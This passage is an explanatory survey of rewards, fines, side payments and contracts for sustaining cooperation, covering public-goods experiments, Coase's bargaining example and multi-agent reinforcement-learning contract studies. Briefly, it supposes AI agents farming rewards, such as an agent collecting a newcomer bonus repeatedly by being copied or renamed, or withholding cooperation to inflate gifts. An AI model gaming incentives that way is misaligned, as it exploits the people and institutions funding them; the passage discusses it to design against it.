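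Society loses less from rewards than the authority spends on them, because a reward only moves money around, whereas carrying out a fine leaves both sides poorer. If the three players fund the rewards through an equal tax, each pays 1/2 in tax, gets it back as a reward, and keeps the 1/2 gained from the pool. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rewards and fines by total welfare, meaning everyone's payoffs minus what the institution spends. By its formula, in a population of 100 where a unit of spending changes a payoff by the same amount whether it goes to rewards or fines, rewards produce more welfare as long as that amount is at least 0.09. In its simulations, welfare was usually highest with no fines, unless the benefits of cooperation were many times the cost.

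That comparison favours rewards more than it should. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over the periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors, which leaves out the periods when everyone cooperates and a threat of fines costs nothing. Because they use a total rather than an average, a policy can also score higher just by making the mixed periods last longer. The result is better evidence for using rewards to establish cooperation than for using them to maintain it.

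### First carrot, then stick

If rewards are cheaper at the start and fines are cheaper at the end, an authority could start with rewards and switch to fines. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) works out when to switch. In its model, people from a very large population meet in random groups to play a public-goods game. An institution has a fixed budget for each group. It divides any money for rewards equally among the contributors, and any money for punishment equally among the defectors. Strategies that earn more than average spread through the population.

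Chen and colleagues prove that the institution should spend its whole budget on rewards while cooperators are below a certain share of the population, and its whole budget on punishment above that share. A fixed budget gives each person a stronger incentive when fewer people share it. So if a unit of spending changes a payoff equally either way, the institution should target the smaller group and switch at 50 per cent, regardless of the size of the budget or how productive contributions are. If punishment changes payoffs more per unit spent, the switch should come earlier.

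To see how much this saves in the three-player game, suppose the authority has 1.05 to spend in each round and players change their minds one at a time.

1. Nobody contributes, so the authority offers rewards. The first player to contribute would receive the full 1.05, which is more than the 0.5 that contributing loses.
2. With one contributor, it still offers rewards. A second contributor would get half the budget, 0.525, which is just enough.
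3. With two contributors, it switches to fines. The remaining player would face the full 1.05 alone, and contributes to avoid it.

From then on, the authority spends nothing unless someone defects. Using only rewards or only fines would require a budget above 1.5, because three contributors would have to share the rewards and, at the start, three defectors would share the punishment.

The saving is larger in Chen and colleagues' main example, where groups have five players, contributions of 1 double in the pool, and rewards and fines have equal effects per unit spent. Their equations imply that rewards alone guarantee full cooperation only with a budget above 0.6 per player. Fines alone need as much to get cooperation started, but only 0.12 to keep it going. Switching from rewards to fines achieves full cooperation from any starting point with about 0.31. Restoring full cooperation after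 a single defector appears costs 1,000 to 100,000 times more with rewards than with fines, because the institution has to keep paying all the cooperators while it waits for the defector to change.

The results hold when people interact only with their neighbours, and when individuals or the institution sometimes make mistakes. The model assumes that the institution can identify contributors, that nobody retaliates against it, and that it reliably punishes once it has switched. It also leaves out rewards for defectors and punishments for cooperators. Most importantly, people in the model copy strategies that have done well and do not plan ahead, so they never try to prolong the rewards.

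Chen and colleagues note that people in experiments often start with rewards and switch to punishment as contributions fall. Under their model, the switch should instead come as contributions rise.

### Experiments with people

Much of the experimental work on this question follows Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). After each round of a public-goods game, participants saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. The option to punish raised contributions significantly, but punishing was expensive. In groups that stayed together, people at first earned less than they did without punishment, but by the last round they earned about 20 per cent more.

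Those earnings figures come from *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007), which added rewards to the comparison. The researchers put 144 students into groups of four. Each token a student contributed cost 10 cents and returned 5 cents to every member, the same rates as in the three-player example. After ten ordinary rounds, most groups played ten more in which members could also spend up to six extra tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward moved 10 cents from giver to recipient, while each one spent on a sanction cost both people 10 cents. The screen listed members in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or tell who had punished them.

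| Share of the extra tokens spent on | First round with the option | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewards, when only rewards were possible** | 41% | 3% |
| **Sanctions, when only sanctions were possible** | 31% | 16% |
| **Rewards, when both were possible** | 42% | 8% |
| **Sanctions, when both were possible** | 8% | 10% |

Rewards alone raised contributions for a while, but by the last round contributions had fallen below those of groups that could use neither rewards nor sanctions. Sanctions alone kept contributions above half, but the advantage over groups with neither option was too small to rule out chance. Groups with only sanctions also wasted the most money. Groups with both options contributed and earned the most.

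Rewards failed because people stopped giving them. Everyone knew when the game would end, and people gained no traceable benefit from giving a reward. When a student did receive one token of reward, they contributed about one more token in the next round, while one token of sanction increased contributions by only about a tenth of a token.

In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002) also found that rewards and punishments work best together. One person proposed how to split $2.40 with another, whom they would never meet again. In some versions, the responder could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, lower them, or do either. Rewards alone had little effect on cooperation, punishments alone had some, and the two together had a dramatic effect. Without punishments, a responder can withhold a reward from a selfish proposer but can't reduce the share the proposer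 kept.

Later experiments were less favourable to punishment. In 2008 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players could also pay to punish each other. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to punish.

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), 192 people played a public-goods game for 50 rounds in groups of four. They did not know how many rounds there would be, and they could recognise each other between rounds. After each round, some groups could reward, some could punish, some could do both, and some could do neither. Contributions declined in the groups with neither option and stayed high in the other three, with no clear difference among them. Over time, people rewarded more and punished less.

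Groups that could reward also earned more than groups that could only punish, but this is weaker evidence for rewards than it seems, because a reward in this experiment was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. Rewarding therefore created extra money whether or not it affected contributions. The three kinds of group earned about the same share of the most they could have earned. The groups that could both reward and punish provide stronger evidence. Among them, groups more likely to reward people who contributed at least the average had higher contributions, while the tendency to punish low contributors had no detectable relationship with contributions. But these groups chose how much to reward and punish, so something else about them may explain the pattern.

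The studies by Sefton and Rand therefore disagree about whether rewards last, and they differ in at least three ways that could explain it:

- **Cost ratio.** Sefton's rewards only moved money from one person to another, so two people who rewarded each other gained nothing. Rand's rewards created value, so exchanging them was worthwhile in itself.
- **Length of play.** Sefton's participants had ten rounds with a known end, in which the reasoning backwards described earlier removes any selfish reason to reward. Rand's had 50 rounds and did not know when the game would end.
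- **Identity.** Rand's participants could return a favour to the person who had done it, and could also take revenge on a punisher. Sefton's could do neither.

All three changed together, so the two experiments cannot show which matters most. A better test would change one at a time, for example by running Rand's game with rewards that only transfer money.

Retaliation also varies between countries. Rand and colleagues cite research on "antisocial" punishment, in which low contributors punish high ones. Such punishment is rare among participants from the United States and Britain but common in places such as Greece and Oman, where allowing punishment could easily make a group worse off.

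*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. On average, rewards increased cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The average participant who could be rewarded was more cooperative than about 70 per cent of the control group, compared with about 76 per cent for the average participant who could be punished. Both incentives worked better when they cost something to give, perhaps because paying for them shows that the giver cares about the group. Punishment also worked better when the same people stayed together. The figures measure cooperation, not earnings, and exclude conditions that offered both incentives at once, which did best in two of the experiments above. A more recent review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing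 cooperation in commons*, also finds it unclear which incentive works better.

The experiments suggest that rewards work well when people expect to meet again, can recognise each other, and can offer something worth more to the recipient than to the giver. They give little reason to think that rewards generally work better than punishments.

### Who pays

Someone has to pay for an incentive, and everyone would prefer that someone else did. Suppose that Ann could reward Bob for contributing in the three-player game. His contribution brings her 1/2, but he needs a reward of slightly more than 1/2 to contribute, so she would lose by paying all of it herself. Carol would also gain 1/2 from his contribution, so she and Ann could gain almost 1/2 between them if they split the payment.

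If giving Bob a reward worth slightly over 1/2 cost only 1/4, either woman could profitably pay for it alone. But if Ann paid, she would gain 1/4 while Carol gained 1/2 for nothing, so each would wait for the other to pay. Economists call this second-order free-riding, which means enjoying the cooperation that incentives produce while leaving others to pay for the incentives. The same problem affects punishment and finding out who contributed. Punishing people who fail to punish doesn't solve it, because someone has to pay for that punishment too.

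A compulsory fee avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues found that charging everyone an equal share of the budget left their results unchanged. The fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it does not affect which strategy does better. But it requires an authority that can collect it from people who don't want to pay.

Rewards that create value are another solution. Suppose the giver of a reward gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3. Two players who reward each other then each gain 2 per round. If one of them stops contributing to the pool, the other can punish them by withholding the reward. The free-rider loses 3 and the punisher saves 1, so the punisher gains in the short run, although this may end a profitable exchange. Players still have to make their rewards depend on contributions to the pool, since two players could otherwise reward each other while both free-ride on the rest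 of the group.

### Misbehaving to be bought off

Rewards for improvement can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop, because an agent can farm them by creating a problem in order to be paid for ending it. Suppose a factory can dispose of its waste safely for 1, while dumping it in the river would cost 2 in lost customers. The factory has no reason to dump. If the town then offers 3 to any factory that stops dumping, the factory can dump once, lose an extra 1, and collect 3 for stopping.

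The dumping is a way of extracting money under the test for threats from an earlier section, even though the factory has made no demand. A company that had always found it cheaper to dump would not be extracting anything, though the two may look the same to an outsider.

Switching from rewards to fines also gives contributors a reason to keep cooperation low enough that the rewards continue. In the three-player example with a budget of 1.05, a sole contributor gets 0.55 per round, counting the reward and its share of the pool. When a second player joins, each contributor gets 0.525, and once all three contribute and the rewards stop, each gets 0.5. The first contributor is therefore slightly better off if nobody follows. With a budget of 1.4, the three figures are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so a larger budget makes the problem worse. Contributors who plan ahead might discourage others from joining,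 or take turns defecting so that the authority never switches to fines.

An authority can make farming less profitable by basing payments on behaviour from before anyone knew about the scheme or, at greater cost, by rewarding long-standing cooperators as well as recent converts. The town could also fine the factory more than the 2 it would gain by dumping and then stopping. Bonuses for newcomers are especially risky with AI agents, since an agent could collect the same bonus many times if its operator can copy or rename it.

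### Serving cooperators before threateners

An agent with limited time or resources can reward cooperation by helping cooperators first. Suppose it can help two of three clients each day. Being helped adds 4 to a client's payoff, and making a threat subtracts 1. If no client makes a threat and the agent chooses at random, each client gets about 2.67 a day on average.

If the agent helps threateners first, a client who threatens alone is certain to get help and ends up with 3. Threatening is the better choice whatever the other two clients do, so all three threaten. This puts them back on equal terms, and each averages about 1.67. The agent creates a social dilemma among its own clients by giving in to threats.

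If the agent helps cooperators first, a client who threatens alone gets no help and loses 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the others do. The agent spends no more than before and changes only who receives the help.

The example leaves out what a client does after the agent turns it away. If a rejected threatener can do serious damage, the agent must choose whether to give in or refuse, as described in the previous section, and its queue is only as credible as its willingness to refuse. A threatener that mimics cooperators will also get good service until it makes a demand.

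New clients are another difficulty. If the agent puts everyone without a record last, honest newcomers may never get the chance to build one. If it treats them as cooperators, a threatener can return under a new name. Reserving a few low-value places for newcomers would limit both problems. A past threatener has nothing to gain by changing unless it can earn back its place. The agent should let it do so by cooperating for a while, but shouldn't pay it to give up threats, since that would bring back the farming problem.

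### Choosing partners

Agents that can choose whom to deal with can reward cooperators without paying them anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, suppose cooperators stay with a partner who cooperated and leave one who defected, and a player gets 0 while looking for a new partner. Two cooperators who stay together get 2 each in every round. A defector gets 3, loses its partner, and spends m rounds on average finding another cooperator, so it averages 3/(1 + m) per round, which is less than 2 if the search takes more than half a round on average.

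A threat to leave is also easier to make credible than a threat to punish at a loss to oneself, because an agent who stays with a partner who always defects gets at most 1 per round. Leaving becomes worthwhile once the expected gain from a better partner exceeds what the agent loses by searching for one.

If a defector can find a new victim at once, m is zero and the defector earns 3 in every round. A slow search makes defection less profitable, but it also hurts a cooperator who leaves. Reliable public records reduce this tradeoff because they let cooperators find each other quickly while defectors keep looking.

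Partner choice also requires that both sides have alternatives. Otherwise, the side that can replace its partner may extort the other, as some players did in the experiment on power described earlier. It also protects only benefits that a group can keep from outsiders. A research consortium can expel a member that never shares its results, but countries cannot exclude a polluter from a cleaner atmosphere.

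### Learning agents that reward each other

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. In 2020 Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup studied "gifting", in which such agents have an extra action that gives some reward to another agent. An agent may not discover a reason to give, because it loses out immediately and any benefit comes only after the recipient has changed its behaviour.

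Jiachen Yang and colleagues addressed this in the same year with a method called learning to incentivize others. Each agent learns a rule for how much to reward the others for what they do:

1. The giver rewards a recipient for certain actions.
2. The recipient adjusts its behaviour to get more total reward, including the gifts.
3. The giver calculates how its gifts changed what the recipient learned, and adjusts its rule to increase its own later earnings after subtracting the cost of the gifts.

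In one test game, an agent could leave a room only if another agent pulled a lever, which brought the second agent a small penalty and no benefit. Agents trained in the usual way did badly, whereas agents using the new method learned to reward another agent for pulling the lever. The approach suits this game because escaping is worth far more than the reward given. In the three-player public-goods game, a single agent would have to give up more to get a contribution than it would gain from it.

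The method also relies on the recipient adjusting to each gift without considering why it was given. A recipient that understood how the giver learns could withhold cooperation until the gifts grew, which is another form of farming. A language model that is not retrained between encounters will not change as the third step assumes. A reward can influence it only through the goals in its instructions and what it can read about earlier exchanges.

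In more recent models, such as that of Nguyen and colleagues, a central institution often gives the rewards. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) model an institution that divides a limited budget between getting agents to join an agreement and getting them to keep it. They find that rewards do better than punishments. With a central funder, agents no longer need to learn when giving a gift will benefit them, but they have to trust the institution to pay.

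## Contracts and how payments change the game

An agent that rewards others for cooperating must fund the rewards, and carrying out a fine leaves both sides poorer. Players can avoid both problems with a contract, which is an advance agreement to pay each other amounts that depend on what each of them does. The payments sum to zero, so whatever one player pays, another receives, and they take effect only if every player accepts the contract.

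### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a payment

Suppose Row and Column agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The contract changes the payoffs as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant for both players, so both cooperate and neither pays anything.

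Any payment above 1 has this effect. It takes away the extra 1 a player could gain by defecting against a cooperator, which removes greed. It also makes up for the 1 a player would lose by cooperating with a defector, which removes fear.

The size of the payment still matters if someone defects by accident. With a payment of 1.5, both players end up with 1.5, so they share the loss equally. With a payment of 10, the player who defected gets −7 and the other gets 10, which gives each player a reason to provoke the other's mistakes.

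Before they play, each player decides whether to accept the contract. They get 2 each if both accept and 1 each if either refuses, so accepting is never worse than refusing. The contract takes effect only if both accept, which protects a player who accepts when the other refuses. If Row alone had to pay for defecting, Row would cooperate, Column would defect, and Row would get 0.

### Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser

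The economist Ronald Coase did much to develop the idea that people can bargain their way out of such problems. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. The first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2, the third another $3 and the fourth another $4.

Suppose the cattle-raiser has room for three steers, and each earns him $2.50 before he pays for any damage. Two steers are best for him and the neighbouring farmer combined, since the third would earn $2.50 but do $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he stops at two. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give up the third, and he will accept anything over $2.50. He keeps two steers either way, and the law affects only who pays whom.

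Coase calls it very unrealistic to assume that such bargains cost nothing. People have to find each other, negotiate, write down the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. The neighbours together gain only $0.50 from giving up the third steer, so they won't make an agreement that costs more than that. The size of the herd then does depend on the law. Coase thinks that government regulation may well work better than private bargaining when a nuisance such as smoke affects a large number of people.

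The bargain also works only if someone can count the cattle, a court will enforce the payment, and money can make up for the loss. Money would be of little use to a farmer who needed the crop to survive a famine.

Bargaining can also reward bad behaviour. If the cattle-raiser convinces the farmer that he would otherwise keep four steers, the most the farmer would pay to get the herd down to two rises from $3 to $6. It would rise to $7 if the farmer could not fence off his land for $9. Coase acknowledges this manoeuvre but replies that it doesn't change the final number of cattle. The farmer may still pay more because of it, much as the factory in the previous section could profit by dumping waste in order to be paid to stop.

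### Why promises of payment are not enough

Yamada points out in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* that Coase did not specify what form the agreement should take. In the simplest form, each player makes a binding promise to pay the others, without asking for their consent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row and Column could each promise to pay the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating. Both would then cooperate, and the payments would cancel out.

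Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* that binding promises of payment do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and making promises is free. This may seem surprising, because if one player gains less from an action than the others lose, the others can offer that player an amount between the gain and the loss to give it up.

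The argument fails because it assumes that players will use promises only to compensate each other. A player can also use a promise to commit itself, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a lopsided version of Chicken.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
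| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight. This outcome is already an equilibrium, so the players could reach it without payments. But suppose Row promises to pay Column 20 if it occurs. Row would then get −19 by swerving while Column goes straight, which is worse than crashing. Going straight is now dominant for Row, so Column swerves. Row gets 2 instead of 1, Column gets 0 instead of 2, and Row never has to pay the 20.

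Column can do the same by promising to pay Row 20 if Column swerves while Row goes straight. If both make their promises at once, both go straight and each gets −10.

No pair of fixed promises is stable in this game. Row can promise to return whatever Column has promised and add its own promise of 20, which guarantees Row a payoff of 2. Column can guarantee itself 2 in the same way. But no outcome gives them more than 3 in total, so at least one of them gets less than 2 and would gain by changing its promises.

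### Requiring everyone's acceptance

Row's trick works because Column can't turn down the promise of 20. If Column could refuse it, Row would no longer be committed to going straight. Yamada (2003), in *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, studies a game in which players make binding offers about what they will pay and which payments they will accept. Any actions that maximise the total payoff can then occur in equilibrium, if the players' agreements depend on one another.

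The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this last condition matters. Each player would get 3 instead of 2 if only the other had to pay for defecting. So if Row and Column could accept the two halves of the contract separately, each would accept the other's promise to pay and refuse to make its own.

In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada (2005) finds that two players can, in a certain sense, sustain efficient outcomes better when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

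With three or more players, someone may prefer to stay out of the agreement. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 to a pool, and each contribution returns 0.6 to every player. If all three contribute, each gains 0.8. If only two sign a contract to contribute, they gain 0.2 each and the third, who contributes nothing, gains 1.2, so everyone would like to be the one who stays out. A contract that is void unless all three sign removes this temptation, but only if the other two would not sign a smaller contract after a refusal. They probably would sign one, since each would gain 0.2 from it.

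*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) allows for this by letting talks continue after some players stay away, with any existing contract still in force. If the talks are unlikely enough to break off, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone takes part immediately and agrees to divide the gains by the Nash bargaining solution described earlier, though players won't necessarily reach it.

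### Paying in small steps

Geffner and colleagues propose letting players build up their promises gradually. In one of their games, each player chooses A or B. Each gets 0 if both choose A and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, Row gets 10 and Column gets −3. Column is better off choosing A whatever Row does, so both choose A, even though they would get 7 in total if both chose B.

Row could promise to pay Column for choosing B. A payment slightly above 1 is enough to make B Column's best reply when Row plays B, so a selfish Row would offer no more than that. Column would then end up with about −2, which is worse than the 0 it started with.

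Suppose instead that any player can cancel all the promises before play begins. The players could then follow this plan:

1. Row promises to pay Column 6 if both choose B, which would leave Row with 4 and Column with 3.
2. If Row has made exactly this promise, both let it stand and choose B.
3. If Row has promised anything else, both vote to cancel and choose A.

Row gets 0 if it offers too little, so it offers 6. But Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that players can cancel one another's binding promises.

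Geffner and colleagues instead cap how much each player can promise in one round. After every round, the players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the promises end and the game starts, with all existing promises still binding. With a cap of 1, Row adds 1 to its promise in each of six rounds, until Row would get 4 and Column would get 3 if both chose B. If anyone departs from the plan, the others vote to stop and everyone chooses A. The departing player can't prevent this, because promises worth only 1 are too small to make A a bad reply to A. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament talks, where each side gives up its weapons gradually so that neither is suddenly exposed.

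They prove that, starting from almost any equilibrium of a finite game, there is a cap that lets the players reach any division of the highest total payoff that gives each of them more than that equilibrium did. The exceptions are equilibria that a tiny promise could destroy. In one example, an equilibrium gives each player 5, but one of them could switch to another action and do equally well. By making two tiny promises, that player can leave only one equilibrium, in which it gets about 9 and the other gets 2. That player therefore has no reason to wait for the best joint outcome, which would give them 6 each.

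The players may not need to pay each other. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could promise in every round to destroy another 0.4 of its own payoff if it alone defects. After three rounds, defecting against a cooperator would bring 1.8 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. These promises remove the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed), but not the incentive to defect against a defector (fear). Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and the players need it as their threat against anyone who abandons the plan.

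All this shows what players can achieve, but not what they will achieve. Dubey and Sahi (2024) warn in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* that agreed transfers may support a huge number of equilibria, as in the folk theorem for repeated games. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default division, such as equal shares of the gain, for players who have not agreed on another, though this helps only if the players accept the default as fair.

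### Contracts between learning agents

Much of the current work on contracts between AI agents began with *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022). In it, reinforcement-learning agents that each try to maximise their own reward can sign a contract before the game starts. One agent proposes a contract from a permitted set, and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, the environment automatically moves reward between the agents as the contract requires. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

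In a Markov game, agents act over many steps, and each action affects the situation they face next. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium with contracts produces the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than the result about small steps, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists.

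To prove this, suppose the agents expected to end up with less than the highest total reward. The proposer could then offer a contract that prescribes the best joint plan, heavily penalizes anyone who departs from it, and gives each of the others slightly more than they would get by refusing. They would accept, and the proposer would keep the rest. An outcome with less than the highest total therefore can't be an equilibrium, because the proposer would gain by offering this contract.

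The argument depends on each assumption. The contract has to be able to specify the best plan and set a large enough penalty, and the agents have to observe one another's actions so that the penalty falls on the one that broke the contract. Reward also has to be transferable. In a simulation, the programmer can subtract it from one agent and add it to another, but agents that work for different companies would need money or something else that both companies value. The result also no longer holds if several agents can make proposals.

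A theorem about equilibrium does not show that agents will learn to reach it. At first, an agent doesn't know how to behave under a contract, so even a good contract brings it little and it learns to reject contracts. It then never gets the practice that would have shown it their value. The training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), deals with this by splitting the training in two:

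1. The agents play under many randomly chosen contracts, whether or not they would have accepted them. Each learns how to act best under any contract it is given.
2. The researchers then hold this behaviour fixed, and the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

The researchers tested contracts in simple one-move games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with each payoff 3 lower than in the one used here. They also tested them in longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and shared resource use. In the resource game, agents gather apples that grow back more slowly where few are left, and a contract can make an agent pay the others for picking in a sparse area. In the pollution game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and a contract can pay whoever cleans it.

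Contracts raised the agents' total reward above what selfish agents achieved without them. The paper presents the gains as charts and rankings of the methods, which show more clearly that contracts helped than how much they helped. The researchers chose the kind of contract for each game, such as a payment for cleaning, and the agents settled its size. The agents therefore did not have to work out that cleaning was the behaviour worth paying for, which is a large part of the problem.

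The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), shows that a richer set of possible contracts generally leads to higher total reward, even when agents can observe only part of what is happening. But a richer set also takes longer to search, so its designer has to balance the quality of the best contract against the difficulty of finding it. Later researchers have let language models write and negotiate their own contracts, as the next section describes.

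### Who gets the surplus

The theorem guarantees a high total payoff but not a fair division. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could propose a contract in which any defector pays the other player 3 and Column pays Row 0.9 if both cooperate. Cooperation is still dominant for both, and it gives Row 2.9 and Column 1.1. Column would get only 1 by refusing, so it accepts. In equilibrium, Row asks for the whole gain from cooperation, so Row gets 3 and Column gets 1.

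This is the Ultimatum Game again, and people often refuse such offers. An agent could also refuse unfair contracts some of the time, as described earlier, to make them unprofitable. But refusals waste the gain from cooperating, so the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold. Choosing the proposer at random would give each player 2 on average, though one of them would still do badly each time.

The division also depends on what the players expect to happen if one of them refuses. In the original game of Chicken, the highest total payoff is 4, reached when one driver swerves and gets −1 while the other gets 5. If both drivers expect to choose at random after a refusal, each expects a payoff of about −0.05. The proposer can then offer the other driver about that much and keep about 4.05. If both expect the proposer to swerve after a refusal, the other driver will not accept less than 5, and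 the proposer is left with −1. A player can therefore gain by changing what the other expects after a refusal, as the cattle-raiser did by claiming he would keep four steers.

### Actions that nobody can verify

As with threats of punishment, the payment multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain from defecting, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an inspector catches only one defection in ten, the payment has to exceed 10, which may be more than the player owns.

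False accusations raise the payment needed to deter defection. If the inspector catches a defector with probability v but also accuses a cooperator with probability w, defecting raises the chance of having to pay by only v − w, so the payment must exceed 1/(v − w). With v = 0.5 and w = 0.1, it must be above 2.5 instead of 2. When both players cooperate, the wrongful payments cancel out on average, but either player may end up paying more than they receive.

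Sometimes an outsider can see the result but not who caused it. Suppose a court observes only that the players' payoffs add up to 3, which means exactly one of them defected. It can't make both pay, because the transfers in a contract sum to zero. If the contract makes Row pay Column in this case, it discourages Row from defecting but rewards Column for doing so. Payments that depend only on the total therefore can't deter both players.

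The players could instead agree that each will destroy more than 1, or give it to an outsider, whenever the total is 3. Then neither gains by defecting. But after a defection, both would be better off cancelling the penalty, so someone has to stop them from renegotiating.

Even a court that sees everything can enforce only what the contract covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that people rely on culture and law to supply terms that a contract leaves out. For example, a person hired to clean a river would normally understand that they must not tip the waste into a neighbour's field. A learning agent that responds only to the payments in its contract has no reason to avoid dumping it there. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into building AI systems that can fill in missing terms as people do.

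## How contracts are exploited and which terms protect against it

A contract can remove every reason to defect and still be a bad deal for one of the parties. The terms may be unequal, or a partner may sign and then defect. Whoever pays or works first may never get what they were promised in return, and the parties may disagree about what they agreed to. All of these problems have remedies, but each remedy has a drawback.

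### Unequal terms

As the previous section showed, a proposer can keep most of the gain from cooperation, because the other player does better by accepting a deal that gives it slightly more than it would get without one. The proposer can do this by charging a signing fee. Suppose Row will sign the earlier contract, in which a defector pays the other player 1.5, only if Column also pays a fee of 0.9. Column owes the fee whatever either player does afterwards, so both still cooperate, and Row gets 2.9 and Column 1.1.

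A fee is more dangerous when the payment for defecting is too small. If that payment were 0.5, both players would still defect, leaving Row with 1.9 and Column with 0.1, which is worse for Column than having no contract. Column could protect itself by agreeing to owe the fee only if both cooperate. But mutual cooperation would then give Column 1.1 instead of 2, so the payment for defecting would have to exceed 1.9 instead of 1 to stop Column from defecting.

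To bring the fee down, Column can refuse some unfair offers at random, as described earlier, or look for another partner. Either way, it may lose a deal that was better than nothing. A rule against fees would be simpler, but proposers could no longer recover the cost of arranging a contract, so they might stop offering them.

### Signing and then defecting

The payment of 1.5 deters defection only if someone can collect it. An agent with no money, or one whose operator can delete it after the game, can sign, defect and keep the full payoff of 3.

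The collateral described earlier solves this. Each player deposits 1.5 with a third party or a smart contract before the game and gets it back if they cooperate.

The holder can pass a forfeited deposit to the victim as compensation. A payment of 1 would leave the victim as well off as without a deal, and a payment of 2 would leave it as well off as if its partner had cooperated. A deposit just above 1 is enough to deter defection, but wouldn't fully compensate the victim if its partner defected anyway. A deposit above 2 gives the victim a reason to provoke or fake a breach. Deposits also tie up money and exclude agents who can't afford them.

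Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, studied which strategies spread when agreements cost something to arrange. Their agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each payoff 1 lower than in the version used here, and tend to copy whoever does well. A proposer offers its partner an agreement to cooperate and pays a cost ε to arrange it. If the partner refuses, they don't play and each gets 0. If the partner signs and defects, it pays the proposer compensation δ. Proposers compete with four other types:

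- Cooperators always cooperate, and sign if asked.
- Defectors always defect and never sign.
- Fake signers sign and then defect.
- Free-riders cooperate if someone offers them an agreement and defect otherwise, but never pay to arrange one.

Suppose half the population are proposers and half are fake signers. When two proposers meet, only one of them has to pay for the agreement, so each gets 1 − ε/2 on average. A proposer who meets a fake signer gets −1 + δ − ε. A fake signer gets 2 − δ from a proposer and 0 from another fake signer. Proposers do better on average when

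(1 − ε/2) + (−1 + δ − ε) > 2 − δ, which means δ > 1 + 3ε/4.

The compensation must exceed the gain from defecting by enough to cover the cost of arranging agreements. If agents who sign and then defect escape payment half the time, the compensation must be twice as large. Raising it well above this minimum made little difference in the simulations.

Han and colleagues also compared agreements with punishing defectors without a prior agreement. To produce as much cooperation for an equally small loss of payoff, the punishment had to be about 14, whereas their main simulations of agreements used compensation of 4. Agreements also prevent the "antisocial" punishment of cooperators, since only someone who has signed can owe compensation. However, a proposer in the model can refuse to interact with a partner who won't sign, and many agents in real dilemmas cannot do that.

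### Free-riding on other people's agreements

Compensation doesn't affect free-riders, because they keep the agreements they sign. The same comparison shows that proposers do better than free-riders only when ε is below 2/3. Above that, free-riders take over, and cooperation collapses because they defect against each other. Punishment works better than agreements in this range because it also affects free-riders.

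Proposers can solve the problem by refusing to play unless the partner pays half the cost. An agreement can then cost up to 2, which is everything the two players gain by cooperating, and the compensation only has to exceed 1 + ε/4. However, proposers lose partners who would have cooperated but won't share the cost. When agreements cost almost nothing to arrange, proposers do slightly better by paying the whole cost themselves.

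Free-riders who accept agreements can even be useful. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* finds that, in a one-shot game, proposers who can't tell in advance who will accept need these free-riders as allies to isolate defectors.

An institution could instead reward agents for signing, for complying, or for both. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) found that with a large enough budget, rewarding those who comply promotes cooperation better than punishing those who don't.

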